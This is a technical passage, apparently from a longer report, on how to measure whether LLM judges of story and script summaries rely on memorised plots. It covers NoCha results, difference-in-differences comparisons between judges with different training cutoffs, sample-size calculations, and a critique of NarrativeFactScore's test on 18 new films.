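Genre alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. Across the six commercial models that Karpinska and colleagues tested on NoCha, pair accuracy was 46.8% for realistic novels set after the Second World War and 38.8% for speculative fiction, such as fantasy. If the company's old stories were all of the first kind and its new ones all of the second, its judge could appear to lose 8 points on new stories without remembering any of the old ones.

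The difficulty of the claims matters even more. The same models got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences from the book were enough to check the claims, and 41.6% when the evidence was spread across the book. The share of true claims can also distort a comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 83.5% of NoCha's false claims correctly but only 55.3% of the true ones. At those rates, it would score 69% if half the claims in a set were true and 58% if 90% were.

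Pham and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims about books. Its pair accuracy was then 76.0% on public-domain books that its training had not covered and 32.2% on NoCha's mostly recent novels. The 44-point gap is more likely to come from how the claims were written, which is the explanation Pham and colleagues give, than from the books being new. Claude wrote the claims about the older books from chapter outlines, while NoCha's human writers may have used small details that an outline leaves out.

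A model can also be more accurate on newer books than on classics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 22.9% of NoCha's pairs about classics right and 42.0% of the pairs about newer books. It had almost certainly seen the classics in training, so harder claims about them explain the gap better than memory does.

Sorting claims by difficulty before comparing them helps a little. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, did this with 40 tasks. On easy tasks, an agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on those from before the model's cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it. On hard tasks, it scored 12.2 before and 20.1 after, so it did not consistently do better on older tasks. With so few tasks in each group, none of these differences is reliable.

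### Comparing judges with different cutoffs

A better design is to have two or more judges with different training cutoffs check the same claims about the same stories. A novel from 2025 can then fall before one judge's cutoff and after another's, while its genre, length and claims stay the same.

| Stories first published in | Judge A, cutoff at the end of 2024 | Judge B, cutoff at the end of 2025 |
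|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86% (old) | 88% (old) |
| 2025 | 76% (new) | 86% (old) |
| 2026 | 75% (new) | 77% (new) |

Judge A loses 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 stories. Judge B loses 2, although both groups are old for it, which suggests that the 2025 claims are slightly harder. The estimated effect of memory is what remains of A's loss:

(86 − 76) − (88 − 86) = 8 points

On the 2026 stories, B loses 9 points and A loses 1, so the second estimate is also 8 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

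*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why one judge is not enough. The paper studies models that "forecast" past events whose outcomes they may already know. In one test, five leading models answered only questions about events that were settled after the models' cutoffs, so none could have remembered an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, probably because they knew more about the period just before those events. Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing one model's scores before and after its cutoff can't separate this legitimate advantage from remembered answers, however many questions the model gets.

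A story judge should benefit less from recent knowledge, because the script supplies the plot. But a novel from 2026 may still mention technology or politics missing from an older model's training data.

Zhang and Stadie applied the method to LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. They compared GPT-4o (stated cutoff October 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) with models whose cutoffs were in 2025. Relative to these later models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points at its own cutoff, and Claude's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model had a statistically significant fall at the other's cutoff. If the problems had simply become harder in October 2023, Claude's success rate should have fallen then too.

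We can't use these 9 points to predict how much accuracy story judges would lose, because a model that remembers a solution can write it down, whereas a judge that remembers a plot also has the script in front of it. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found no significant effect of memory in most of the models they tested, though they did find one in GPT-5.5.

### What can still go wrong

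Harder claims need to lower the two judges' accuracy by about the same amount. Suppose the newer stories have harder claims, which lower a weak judge's accuracy by 6 points and a strong judge's by 1 point. If the weak judge also has the earlier cutoff, the calculation will wrongly attribute the 5-point difference to memory. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched comparison model with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, their estimate of the memory effect rose, though the model they were testing had not changed. Two successive versions from the same developer are often a better match. The company can check the match on two groups of stories that are new to both judges. Both judges' accuracy should change by about the same amount from one group to the other.

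Stated cutoffs are another weak point. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions for periods before and after its reported cutoff and found a difference of only 1.6 points. According to the paper, this comparison can't show how large the effect of memory is, partly because a stated cutoff is not a list of everything the model was trained on. For stories, the closed-book probes described earlier can confirm which books each judge remembers. Leaving out books from the last few months before a cutoff also helps, because few people will have discussed them online by then and including them would make the effect look smaller.

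The way the claims are written can also hide the effect. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, made two kinds of questions from dated papers in mathematics and physics. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, all six models tested did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. On multi-step problems that a model had written from the papers' theorems, eight models did 2.2 points better on the later papers, on average. The multi-step problems also require more reasoning, which may explain part of the contrast. But the drop on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite the problems without changing their solutions. The company should therefore use claims like those in its real summaries, and write them in the same way for every group of stories.

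Even a well-run comparison will measure only how much it helps a judge to remember fairly recent books. A judge probably remembers *The Lord of the Rings* far better than a novel from the year before its cutoff. The difference in accuracy between a very famous story and an unproduced script could therefore be larger than the 8 points in the example.

### Separating memory from reading

Each judge should label the claims twice, once without the story (closed-book) and once with the whole text. The first run shows what the judge remembers, and the second shows how accurate it is in normal use. Suppose accuracy with the whole text falls from 86% on old stories to 78% on new ones. If closed-book accuracy also falls, from 70% to the 50% expected from guessing, memory probably contributed to the loss. If closed-book accuracy is 50% on both groups, harder claims or harder texts are more likely causes,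 though a judge can have useful memory that a closed-book test misses. A judge might also score 86% on both groups with the text, even though its closed-book accuracy is 70% on old stories and 50% on new ones. In that case, it remembers the old stories but doesn't need that memory to reach the same accuracy.

A third run, which gives the judge only the relevant part of the text, shows how much accuracy it loses by having to search. Karpinska and colleagues did this with four collections of short stories. Claude 3 Opus got 63.8% of 69 pairs of claims right when it saw only the relevant story, and 37.7% when it saw the whole collection. The claims and anything the model remembered about them were the same in both runs, so the extra text must have caused the 26-point loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost very little. If a judge like Claude 3 Opus does worse on a long new script than on a short familiar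 story, the drop could seem to come from not remembering the plot when it is mostly due to the difficulty of reading a longer text.

The prompts also have to match. In their tests with retrieved passages, Du and colleagues included the novel's name in the prompt, which may cue memorized plot details. Karpinska and colleagues' prompt contained only the text and the claim. The judges should also label the same claims. In NoCha, GPT-4o could process books containing 617 of the claim pairs and Claude 3 Opus could process books containing 937, so their overall scores cover different sets of books.

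### How many stories it takes

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall from 86% to 78%, the example used earlier for a judge that has sufficient evidence for 70% of claims. The standard formula for the number of claims in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.86 and p₂ is 0.78. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.292 / 0.0064, or about 358 claims per group.

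This assumes that every claim is independent, but claims about the same story tend to be similarly difficult. A judge that confuses two characters may get every claim about them wrong. With m claims per story and a correlation of ρ between them, the company has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 claims per story and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The company then needs about 700 claims, or 35 stories, in each group. The next table shows other cases.

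| Claims per story | Stories per group, correlation 0.05 | Stories per group, correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 69 |
| 20 | 35 | 52 |
| 40 | 27 | 44 |

Doubling the claims per story from 20 to 40 reduces the number of stories needed by only eight and requires over 300 more claims in total, so adding stories is usually better.

The within-story correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but NoCha offers a rough check. In Karpinska and colleagues' statistical model of publication year, differences between claim writers account for about 4% of the variation in whether a judge gets a pair right. This is not quite the correlation within a story, because most writers covered several books. The figure is about 11% in another of their models, which is based on only 121 pairs and four writers. The company should calculate the correlation from its own first results and adjust the number of stories.

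Comparing two judges takes more data than measuring one, because the estimate depends on four accuracies instead of two. If the judges' errors were unrelated, the company would need roughly twice as many stories, or 70 per group. But a claim that is hard for one judge is often hard for another, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. If the correlation between the judges' results on the same claim is 0.3, the company needs about 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 times as many stories, or 49 per group.

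Smaller effects would take too many claims to detect. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 89.35% to 88.0% when the judge had sufficient evidence for 95% of claims. Detecting that fall would take about 8,600 claims per group, even if all the claims were independent. But a loss of 1.35 points would rarely change the company's decision about whether to use the judge.

The same formula can be used to estimate the smallest fall in accuracy that an existing test can detect. Zhang and Stadie set the smallest effect a comparison can reliably find at 2.8 times the standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the formula. The Fiction.liveBench test described by Epoch AI has 36 questions. If half were about old stories and half about new ones, and a model scored around 80%, the smallest detectable fall would be about 37 percentage points.

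Karpinska and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o to check all 2,002 NoCha claims, with the whole book supplied each time, would cost $640, or 32 cents per claim. At that price, 1,400 claims would cost about $450 per judge. Finding 70 stories and labelling the claims reliably would take far more time and money.

### What NoCha shows about old and new books

No published study appears to have run judges with different training cutoffs on the same stories to measure the effect of memory. The closest evidence is in NoCha's appendix, where Karpinska and colleagues split their 2024 results by the books' publication year. The table gives pair accuracy when each judge had the whole book.

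| Judge | All books | Classics (pairs) | Without classics | 2023 books | 2024 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 73.3% (15) | 55.3% | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.0% (48) | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 47.9% (48) | 48.1% | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 22.9% (48) | 42.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 66.7% (15) | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
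| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 31.2% (48) | 34.5% | 37.4% | 30.7% |

Both GPT models did much better on the classics than on newer books, but *The Great Gatsby* was the only classic short enough for them to read. GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 *Gatsby* pairs right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 45% to 92%. The other four judges read more of the classics, and did about as well on them as on newer books, or worse.

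Removing the classics barely changes the overall scores, but they account for only 15 of GPT-4o's 617 pairs, so this doesn't show that memory is unimportant. Even a perfect result on *Gatsby* would have raised GPT-4o's overall score by only 1.1 points. Four books are also too few to show whether judges do better on classics in general, because the result depends heavily on which books and claims the writers chose.

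The 2023 and 2024 books are a fairer comparison, since they are similar in age and the same team collected the claims. Karpinska and colleagues thought the models might have been trained on the 2023 books but probably not on the 2024 books. Two judges did worse on the 2024 books, two did better and two hardly changed. On average, the six judges lost half a point.

Comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models in the LiveCodeBench comparison, gives a rough version of the stronger design. GPT-4o scored 3.3 points lower on the 2024 books than on the 2023 books, while Claude, which has the later cutoff, scored the same on both. Memory would produce a difference in this direction, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The two models also judged partly different sets of books, and the calendar years don't line up well with their cutoffs, since some of the 2023 books came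 out after GPT-4o's cutoff and some of the 2024 books before Claude's.

Karpinska and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all six judges' results and found no significant effect of publication year, but the uncertainty is again large. For a typical pair, estimated accuracy is about 39% for classics and 43% for 2024 books, though the results are compatible with anything from 29% to 58% for the 2024 books. Judges could be 10 points worse on new books than on classics, or 19 points better.

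One less prominent result is closer to what the accuracy model predicts. Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with only a few excerpts from each book, chosen by keyword search. With five excerpts, it got 33.3% of pairs right for the classics, 28.8% for the 2023 books and 26.7% for the 2024 books. With 25 excerpts, the scores were almost equal, at 44.4%, 44.6% and 43.4%. We would expect this pattern if memory filled gaps in the evidence, because it should help most when the judge has little evidence. But there were only 63 pairs about classics, so the 6.6-point difference between the classics and the 2024 books with five excerpts could easily be chance.

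### Invented worlds

The differences between genres in NoCha are better established than any effect of publication year. Pair accuracy was 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction, and 38.8% on speculative fiction. In the statistical model, the judges did significantly worse on speculative fiction than on the other two genres, but the gap between historical and contemporary fiction could be due to chance.

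Karpinska and colleagues suggest that judges can rely more on parametric knowledge when a book is set in the real world. Because nearly all the books were new, this would mostly be general knowledge, not memory of the plots. A judge can draw on its training for how a wartime hospital works, but the rules of an invented kind of magic have to come from the text. *The Great Gatsby* fits their definition of historical fiction and may have raised GPT-4o's score on that genre a little. Without it, GPT-4o would still have got 15 of 22 historical pairs right (68%), compared with 44.2% of the speculative ones.

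Karpinska and colleagues note two other possible explanations. It may be easier to write hard claims about some kinds of book, and the speculative novels were the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average. Length can't explain everything, because the judges did better on the historical novels (133,000 tokens) than on the contemporary ones (115,000).

A film company that produces fantasy should therefore test its judge on fantasy, because a judge that does well on unfamiliar realistic dramas could still do worse on a script with an invented world.

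### Later models

NoCha scores had risen by early 2025, when Pham and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview led with a pair accuracy of 67.4%. Current models are better still at reading long documents. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Kimi K3 scores highest, at 88.7%. This suggests that the 2024 scores underestimate how accurate a current judge would be, although AA-LCR does not measure pair accuracy on novels.

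Models that read better should also lose less accuracy on new stories. However, a higher score on NoCha's original books would not prove that a model reads better, because models released in 2026 may have trained on reviews of those books.

Few companies have 70 suitable stories, but a company can decide whether to trust its judge without knowing how much remembering plots raises the judge's accuracy. It mainly needs to know how accurate the judge is on the company's own scripts, which takes less data to measure than a difference between two groups. If the judge checked 20 claims from each of ten unproduced scripts and got 80% right, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way.

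## Checking claims against a graph of characters, and the test on 18 new films

A judge may have to combine facts from two scenes to reject the claim "Sauron is pursuing Gandalf". In the first, Frodo finds the Ring at Bag End and picks it up. In the second, Gandalf warns him that Sauron is looking for it. A judge that sees only the warning may not realise that Frodo is the one in danger. Jeong and colleagues developed a measure called NarrativeFactScore for such cases. A model first goes through the whole script and lists how the characters are related. The judge then sees part of this list along with a scene.

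According to their paper, LLM-based measures give accurate feedback on stories in their training data but often fail on others. To show that NarrativeFactScore doesn't have this problem, they tested it on 18 films released after the judge's knowledge cutoff.

### Building the graph

The list of relationships is a character knowledge graph, in which each character is a point and each relationship is an arrow. The program stores each arrow as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Frodo, friend, Sam". GPT-4o-mini extracts the triples from the script one scene at a time. The same model also writes the summary, splits it into claims, judges the claims and revises the summary.

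Characters often go by several names, so the program links each person's names. "Frodo" and "Frodo Baggins" become a single point in the graph. In the prompt's example from *Little Women*, "Mrs. March", "Marmee" and "Mother" are one person. This helps searches find characters under their other names, but it can hide a secret identity. If the graph for *Divine Rivals* treats Carver and Roman as one person, it can't show that Iris doesn't yet know who is writing to her.

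A model may miss or invent a relationship on one pass through a scene, so GPT-4o-mini extracts triples from each scene several times. The program keeps only the relations that come up often enough. If the model produces "Frodo, carries, Ring" nine times, "Frodo, fears, Ring" four times and "Frodo, sells, Ring" once, a threshold of three would keep the first two. A higher threshold makes the graph more consistent but less varied. If a triple describes a character's state and has no object, the arrow leads back to the same character.

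Repetition removes occasional mistakes but not ones that the model makes every time. If GPT-4o-mini has memorized a novel in which two characters are married, it might add the marriage on every pass through an adaptation in which they stay single. The threshold can also remove an important event that happens only once, such as a betrayal.

Jeong and colleagues checked their graphs against relationships people had annotated in a dataset called Conan. The graphs scored 95.65 on BERTScore, compared with 86.26 for graphs a model extracted in one step. This is weak evidence that the relationships are right, because in another of their tests, film summaries with an error in every sentence still scored 92.2 on BERTScore.

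### From a claim to a score

GPT-4o-mini splits the summary into claims, one sentence at a time. For each claim, a search program finds the most similar scene and the three most relevant triples. The judge decides whether the scene and triples support the claim. It is instructed to output 1 if the claim is true and otherwise to explain why it is false. As in FActScore, the score is the share of supported claims.

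GPT-4o-mini also uses the explanations to revise the summary. It receives part of the script, the summary, the rejected claims and the reasons for rejecting them, and writes a corrected summary of about the same length. The new summary can then go through the whole check again.

In one of the paper's examples, a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* yields 12 claims and the judge rejects two, for a score of 83%. One of the two is "Sauron uses a Palantir to see his plans" (a palantír is a seeing stone). The judge receives a scene and the triple "Saruman, own, Palantir", and answers that it is Saruman who uses the stone to learn about Sauron. But in the original summary, Saruman tells Gandalf about Sauron's army, "using a Palantir to see his plans", which could mean that Saruman uses the stone. If so, the summary was right and the model introduced the mistake when it split the sentence.

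The other rejected claim is that Frodo and Sam enjoy a peaceful moment in the Shire. The judge rejected it because Merry and Pippin interrupt them and a farmer chases them all. This doesn't contradict the claim, since the moment could have been peaceful until then. The original sentence did mention the interruption, but splitting it removed the order of events.

The opposite error is also possible, because a summary can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested judges on texts that arrange true statements to suggest a false story. Judges that read the whole text and judges that checked separate claims all had an AUC-ROC below 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The graph is unlikely to help much here, since a triple such as "Frodo, own, Ring" leaves out when Frodo owns it.

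### A true claim that the judge rejected

A second example in the paper uses a correct summary in which Gandalf confronts Frodo about the Ring, reveals its history and tells him that Sauron seeks it to regain power. The summary yields three true claims. For the claim about Sauron, the search returned the triple "Sauron, master of, Ring". The judge took this to mean that Sauron already had the Ring and so did not need to seek it.

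| Round | Claim about Sauron | Correct label | Triples shown | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sauron seeks the Ring to regain power | True | Sauron, master of, Ring | False |
| 2 | Sauron already possesses the Ring and does not seek it | False | Frodo, own, Ring; Sauron, desire, Ring | True |

After the first round, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the summary to match the judge's reason, which introduced a false claim. In the second round, the judge had better triples and correctly explained that Frodo has the Ring and Sauron is looking for it. Yet it labelled the false claim "True" and added a correction. The next revision followed the correction and restored the original sentence.

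Based on the labels, the correct summary scored 67% and the incorrect one 100%. The repair also depended on luck, because the judge was supposed to give a reason only for false claims. If it had followed its instructions and output only 1, the error would have stayed in the summary.

Jeong and colleagues call the triple about Sauron irrelevant. "Ambiguous" is more accurate, since Sauron is the Ring's master in the story but doesn't have it. They write in their limitations section that unrelated triples did not affect the judge's verdicts in their experiments, but this example seems to contradict that.

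It also shows that a judge doesn't always use what it learned in training. GPT-4o-mini almost certainly learned that Sauron has lost the Ring, but it relied on its reading of the triple instead. On an unproduced script, the judge would have no such knowledge to correct a misleading triple.

### Agreement with human readers

The best evidence for NarrativeFactScore comes from comparisons with human labels on the novels in FABLES and the short stories in STORYSUMM. The table gives Kendall correlations between each measure's scores and the human scores.

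| Measure | FABLES | STORYSUMM |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeFactScore | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| FActScore | 0.09 or 0.16 | 0.21 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.14 | 0.22 |

Jeong and colleagues give both figures for FActScore on FABLES. Their abstract describes NarrativeFactScore's correlation as three times higher than the prior approach's, which is true only for the lower figure. With a correlation of 0.33, the measure and the readers order about two out of three pairs of summaries the same way. With 0.09, they agree on 55% of pairs, barely more than chance. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.00003, which means that the correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but not that it is high enough for choosing between two summaries.

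The graph accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the correlation on FABLES fell from 0.33 to 0.16, and with a graph built in one pass it was 0.13. Even if the test used all 130 FABLES summaries, each correlation would have a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the difference between 0.16 and 0.13 is too small to show that a graph built in one pass is worse than none. The drop from 0.33 to 0.16 is more likely to be real. Checking a summary with the full graph took about six minutes, including the time to build the graph, compared with 4.6 minutes for FActScore.

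These results are better evidence about unfamiliar stories than the test on 18 films. Many of the FABLES novels came out close to or after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff of October 2023, few people had read the STORYSUMM stories, and both datasets have human labels. FActScore and LongDocFACTScore did poorly on both, which fits the claim that such measures fail on unfamiliar stories. But they might do just as poorly on famous stories. Jeong and colleagues did not compare the measures with human labels on those, so they did not test the half of their claim about famous stories.

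The paper's opening example even suggests the opposite. In it, an ordinary LLM judge gives 100% to the summary in which Sauron is pursuing Gandalf. The judge makes this error on one of the best-known stories in the training data, and the paper attributes it to poor reasoning about relationships.

Graphs can also help newer models, at least with answering questions. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions about novels, and each question required several facts. It got 89.8% right with facts from a graph designed for stories, and 57.4% with facts from a general-purpose graph called Graphiti. Opus answered 64 of the questions correctly only with the story graph. Graphiti returned no answer to any of these because it could not represent the narrative structure involved. A graph's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the kinds of relationships it can record,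 and one limited to frequent relations between named characters may not help with a claim about a motive or a change of heart.

### Falsified and copied sentences

Jeong and colleagues also ran NarrativeFactScore on the MENSA reference summaries that GPT-4o had falsified. The score dropped from 95.4 for the originals to 40.8 for the false versions, a much larger drop than for ROUGE or BERTScore. A score of zero wasn't expected, because each sentence contains several claims and some of them were still true.

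However, the reference summaries come from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini probably saw many of them in training, so it could have recognised the changed details without using the script. The test also included only changes that made the summaries false. Harmless rewording shifted the measures that Mujahid and colleagues examined, and it may shift NarrativeFactScore too.

TextRank, an older program, provides another check that the paper doesn't discuss. It makes a summary by copying sentences from the source, so nearly all the claims should have support in the script. Yet its summaries of the MENSA films scored only 59.7, compared with 95.4 for Wikipedia's summaries of films in the same dataset.

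This is probably partly because lines from a script make poor claims. In *Black Panther*, T'Challa says, "I never freeze." The model that splits the summary into claims receives one sentence at a time, so it has no reliable way to identify the speaker. Even with the right name, "T'Challa never freezes" is a boast, and he does freeze later in the film. But memory could also explain part of the gap, since GPT-4o-mini is more likely to remember the events in a Wikipedia summary than a minor line of dialogue. Wikipedia-style summaries of unproduced scripts would help separate the two explanations.

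### The test on 18 films

Jeong and colleagues used the revision process on 18 new films from the MovieSum dataset. GPT-4o-mini summarised the films, then judged and revised its summaries three times. They also ran the process on the dataset's 200 test films, which span many years. The table gives the average NarrativeFactScore.

| Version of the summary | 200 test films | 18 new films |
|---|---|---|
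| First draft | 80.56 | 81.30 |
| After one revision | 86.92 | 84.59 |
| After two revisions | 92.04 | 90.47 |
| After three revisions | 94.59 | 93.22 |

The score rose by 11.92 points on the new films and by 14.03 on the test films. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the feedback works on recent stories and doesn't depend on what the model has memorized.

The scores can't show this, because nobody labelled the claims about the 18 films by hand. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, flagged some of the claims, rewrote them to fix what it had flagged and then scored the result, so the score should rise whether or not it was right to flag them.

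Suppose a summary has 100 claims, 10 of them false. The judge rejects 19 claims, only 6 of which are false, so the score is 81%. In the worst case, the revision corrects those 6 but makes the other 13 false, as happened with the claim that Sauron seeks the Ring. The summary then has 17 errors instead of 10, but the judge might give it 100%. Nothing suggests the real revisions were this bad, but the reported scores would look much the same if they were.

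ROUGE and BERTScore are a partly independent check, because they compare the summaries with Wikipedia's. On the 18 films, ROUGE-1 rose from 28.1 to 30.2 over the three revisions and BERTScore from 58.5 to 59.0. The revisions did not make the summaries less like Wikipedia's, but neither measure detects errors well. Saxena and Keller note that longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE scores, so some of the increase could come from added length.

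A test on MENSA with another model has the same weakness. When Qwen2.5-14B performed every step, the score rose from 67.3 to 71.9 after two revisions, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 81.1 to 88.9. Qwen may have written worse summaries or judged them more strictly, and we can't tell which from the scores. Kim and Kim measure the factual accuracy of their summariser, NEXUSSUM, with NarrativeFactScore and report an increase from 90.2 to 96.8 after refinement. If the refinement used feedback from the same judge, that increase is hard to interpret too.

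The test also didn't compare NarrativeFactScore with any other measure. To show that other measures fail on new stories and NarrativeFactScore doesn't, Jeong and colleagues would have had to run another measure, such as FActScore, on both old and new films and compare the verdicts from both measures with human labels.

### Which films were new

The paper does not name the 18 films. MovieSum covers films from 1930 to 2023, so any film released after an October 2023 cutoff must date from the last months of that year. The dataset's preview on Hugging Face includes one such film, Ridley Scott's *Napoleon*. If it is among the 18, the training data of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, already covered much of the story, because it is well-documented history that Napoleon became emperor, married Joséphine and lost at Waterloo.

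Saxena and Keller collected their scripts from public websites, where many of the recent scripts are ones that studios release to promote films for awards. Several films in The Film Stage's list, *Download the 2023 Awards Season Screenplays*, draw on existing books or real lives. *Killers of the Flower Moon* is based on a history book by David Grann, and *The Color Purple* is based on Alice Walker's novel by way of a stage musical. According to Final Draft's *7 Great Oscar Nominated Scripts You Should Read*, *Maestro* tells the story of Leonard Bernstein and *Poor Things* is adapted from a novel by Alasdair Gray. Others on the list, such as *The Holdovers* and *Saltburn*, have original plots. These films are only candidates for the test set, but a set of 18 films from those months could easily contain several stories that were already in the judge's training data.

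Even an original film may be partly familiar to a judge. Many awards contenders appear at festivals months before general release, and critics describe the plots in reviews. Studios also announce casts and storylines early. *DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined what information GPT-4o had about 50 films released after its cutoff, also October 2023. It had information that 20 of them existed. For *Aquaman and the Lost Kingdom*, released in December 2023, its answer included much of the cast and the villain Black Manta's return to seek revenge. It could therefore have accepted a claim about his motive without reading the script.

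GPT-4o was probably not trained on the film itself, since it recognised only about 2% of the still images Duarte and colleagues showed it. GPT-4o-mini is smaller and may recall less. Still, Jeong and colleagues could have checked its recall by giving it the 18 films' titles and asking about their plots. *ScreenWriter* (2024) included a similar control that gave a model only the titles of films from MovieSum.

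### What the scores do suggest

The test shows that the method runs on recent films and that GPT-4o-mini accepts about as many claims about them as about older ones. Its first drafts scored 81.3 on the new films and 80.6 on the test films. Summaries by TextRank and LongT5 also scored slightly higher on the new films. A fourth summariser, LED, scored lower on them, but its output on both sets was too poor for a meaningful comparison.

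If the judge had relied heavily on memory to accept true claims, we would expect it to reject more claims about the new films. It did not, which is weak evidence against a large memory effect. With only 18 films, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. If films' scores typically vary by about 10 points around the average, the average for 18 films has a margin of error of about 5 points. The judge could also have accepted the same share of claims while making more mistakes, by rejecting more true claims and accepting more false ones. And if several of the films had well-known plots, the result may be weak evidence about how the judge handles unfamiliar stories.

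Human labels would have shown whether three rounds of revision reduced the number of errors or only the number the judge reported. Labelling 20 claims from the first draft and 20 from the final version of each summary would take 720 labels. At the rate Kim and colleagues paid for FABLES, this would cost about $1,200, plus the cost of having people read the scripts. The film company could run the same check on its own scripts before letting a judge revise summaries, preferably with readers who don't know which version came first.

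## Other ways to tie the verdict to the text

A character graph takes extra time to build, and an ambiguous entry can mislead the judge, as "Sauron, master of, Ring" did. The film company can try simpler changes first. The easiest is to tell the judge to use only the script.

### Telling the judge to use only the text

Lee and colleagues found that judges often reject answers that match a swapped reference, and they tried to fix this by changing GPT-4o's prompt. One version firmly told it to base its verdict only on the reference, another included worked examples with swapped references, and a third made it reason step by step. A fourth took a majority vote over several step-by-step answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was swapped, on general knowledge (NQ-Open) and science (SciQ).

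| Prompt | NQ-Open, random swap | SciQ, random swap | NQ-Open, plausible swap | SciQ, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Firm instruction | 22.5 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Step by step | 40.3 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Step by step, majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The firm instruction considerably reduced the loss from random swaps, but it reduced the loss from plausible ones by less than 2 points on each of the four question sets. Changes in an adaptation are usually plausible, so the instruction is worth including but probably won't help much. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on all four sets, to about 2 points on two of them, but increased the loss from random swaps on three. It is therefore the better choice for most adaptations, but riskier for a surreal script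 in which events defy common sense.

This failure is sometimes visible in the judge's explanation. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly used its own knowledge instead of the reference. The company can check whether the explanations for rejected claims mention facts that aren't in the script. A judge can also rely on memory without mentioning it, so an explanation with no outside facts is only weak evidence that the verdict was based on the script.

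The rest of the prompt's wording also matters. With another research group's ordinary grading prompt, GPT-4o lost 74.3 points on SciQ with random swaps, compared with 48.7 with the standard prompt. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks medical claims against quotations from clinical guidelines, uses a stricter prompt that would be easy to adapt. The judge may not use outside knowledge and must treat the user's question as context, never as evidence. A version for stories would treat the title and genre the same way. If the quotation contradicts any part of a claim, the whole claim counts as contradicted. When two verdicts are equally justified, the judge must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

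### Choosing better evidence

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the material the judge saw and kept the judge and its instructions the same. On 1,100 claims with human labels, three judges had balanced accuracies of 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it did no better than a cheap judge that had it. The researchers, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the tests. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the targets they had set, and they report the failures.

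One test used 166 answers that models had written from a few retrieved passages. With only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. With only the rest of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

The 11% figure is unlikely to hold for a novel, where it would mean about 13,000 tokens rather than three sentences. In the FABLES experiment, five short passages (about 1% of an average book) worked worse than the whole book. Finding the right passage is also much harder in a novel. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) removed a quotation from each excerpt of literary criticism on seven classic novels and asked models to find it in the full text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole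 novel, found the right passage in 64.7% of 292 cases, while a similarity search ranked it first in 4.5%. Claims about a plot are usually easier to search for than literary criticism, but claims about motives and relationships may not be.

Retrieving the wrong passages can be worse than retrieving none. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages that belonged to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, they fell to 7.5.

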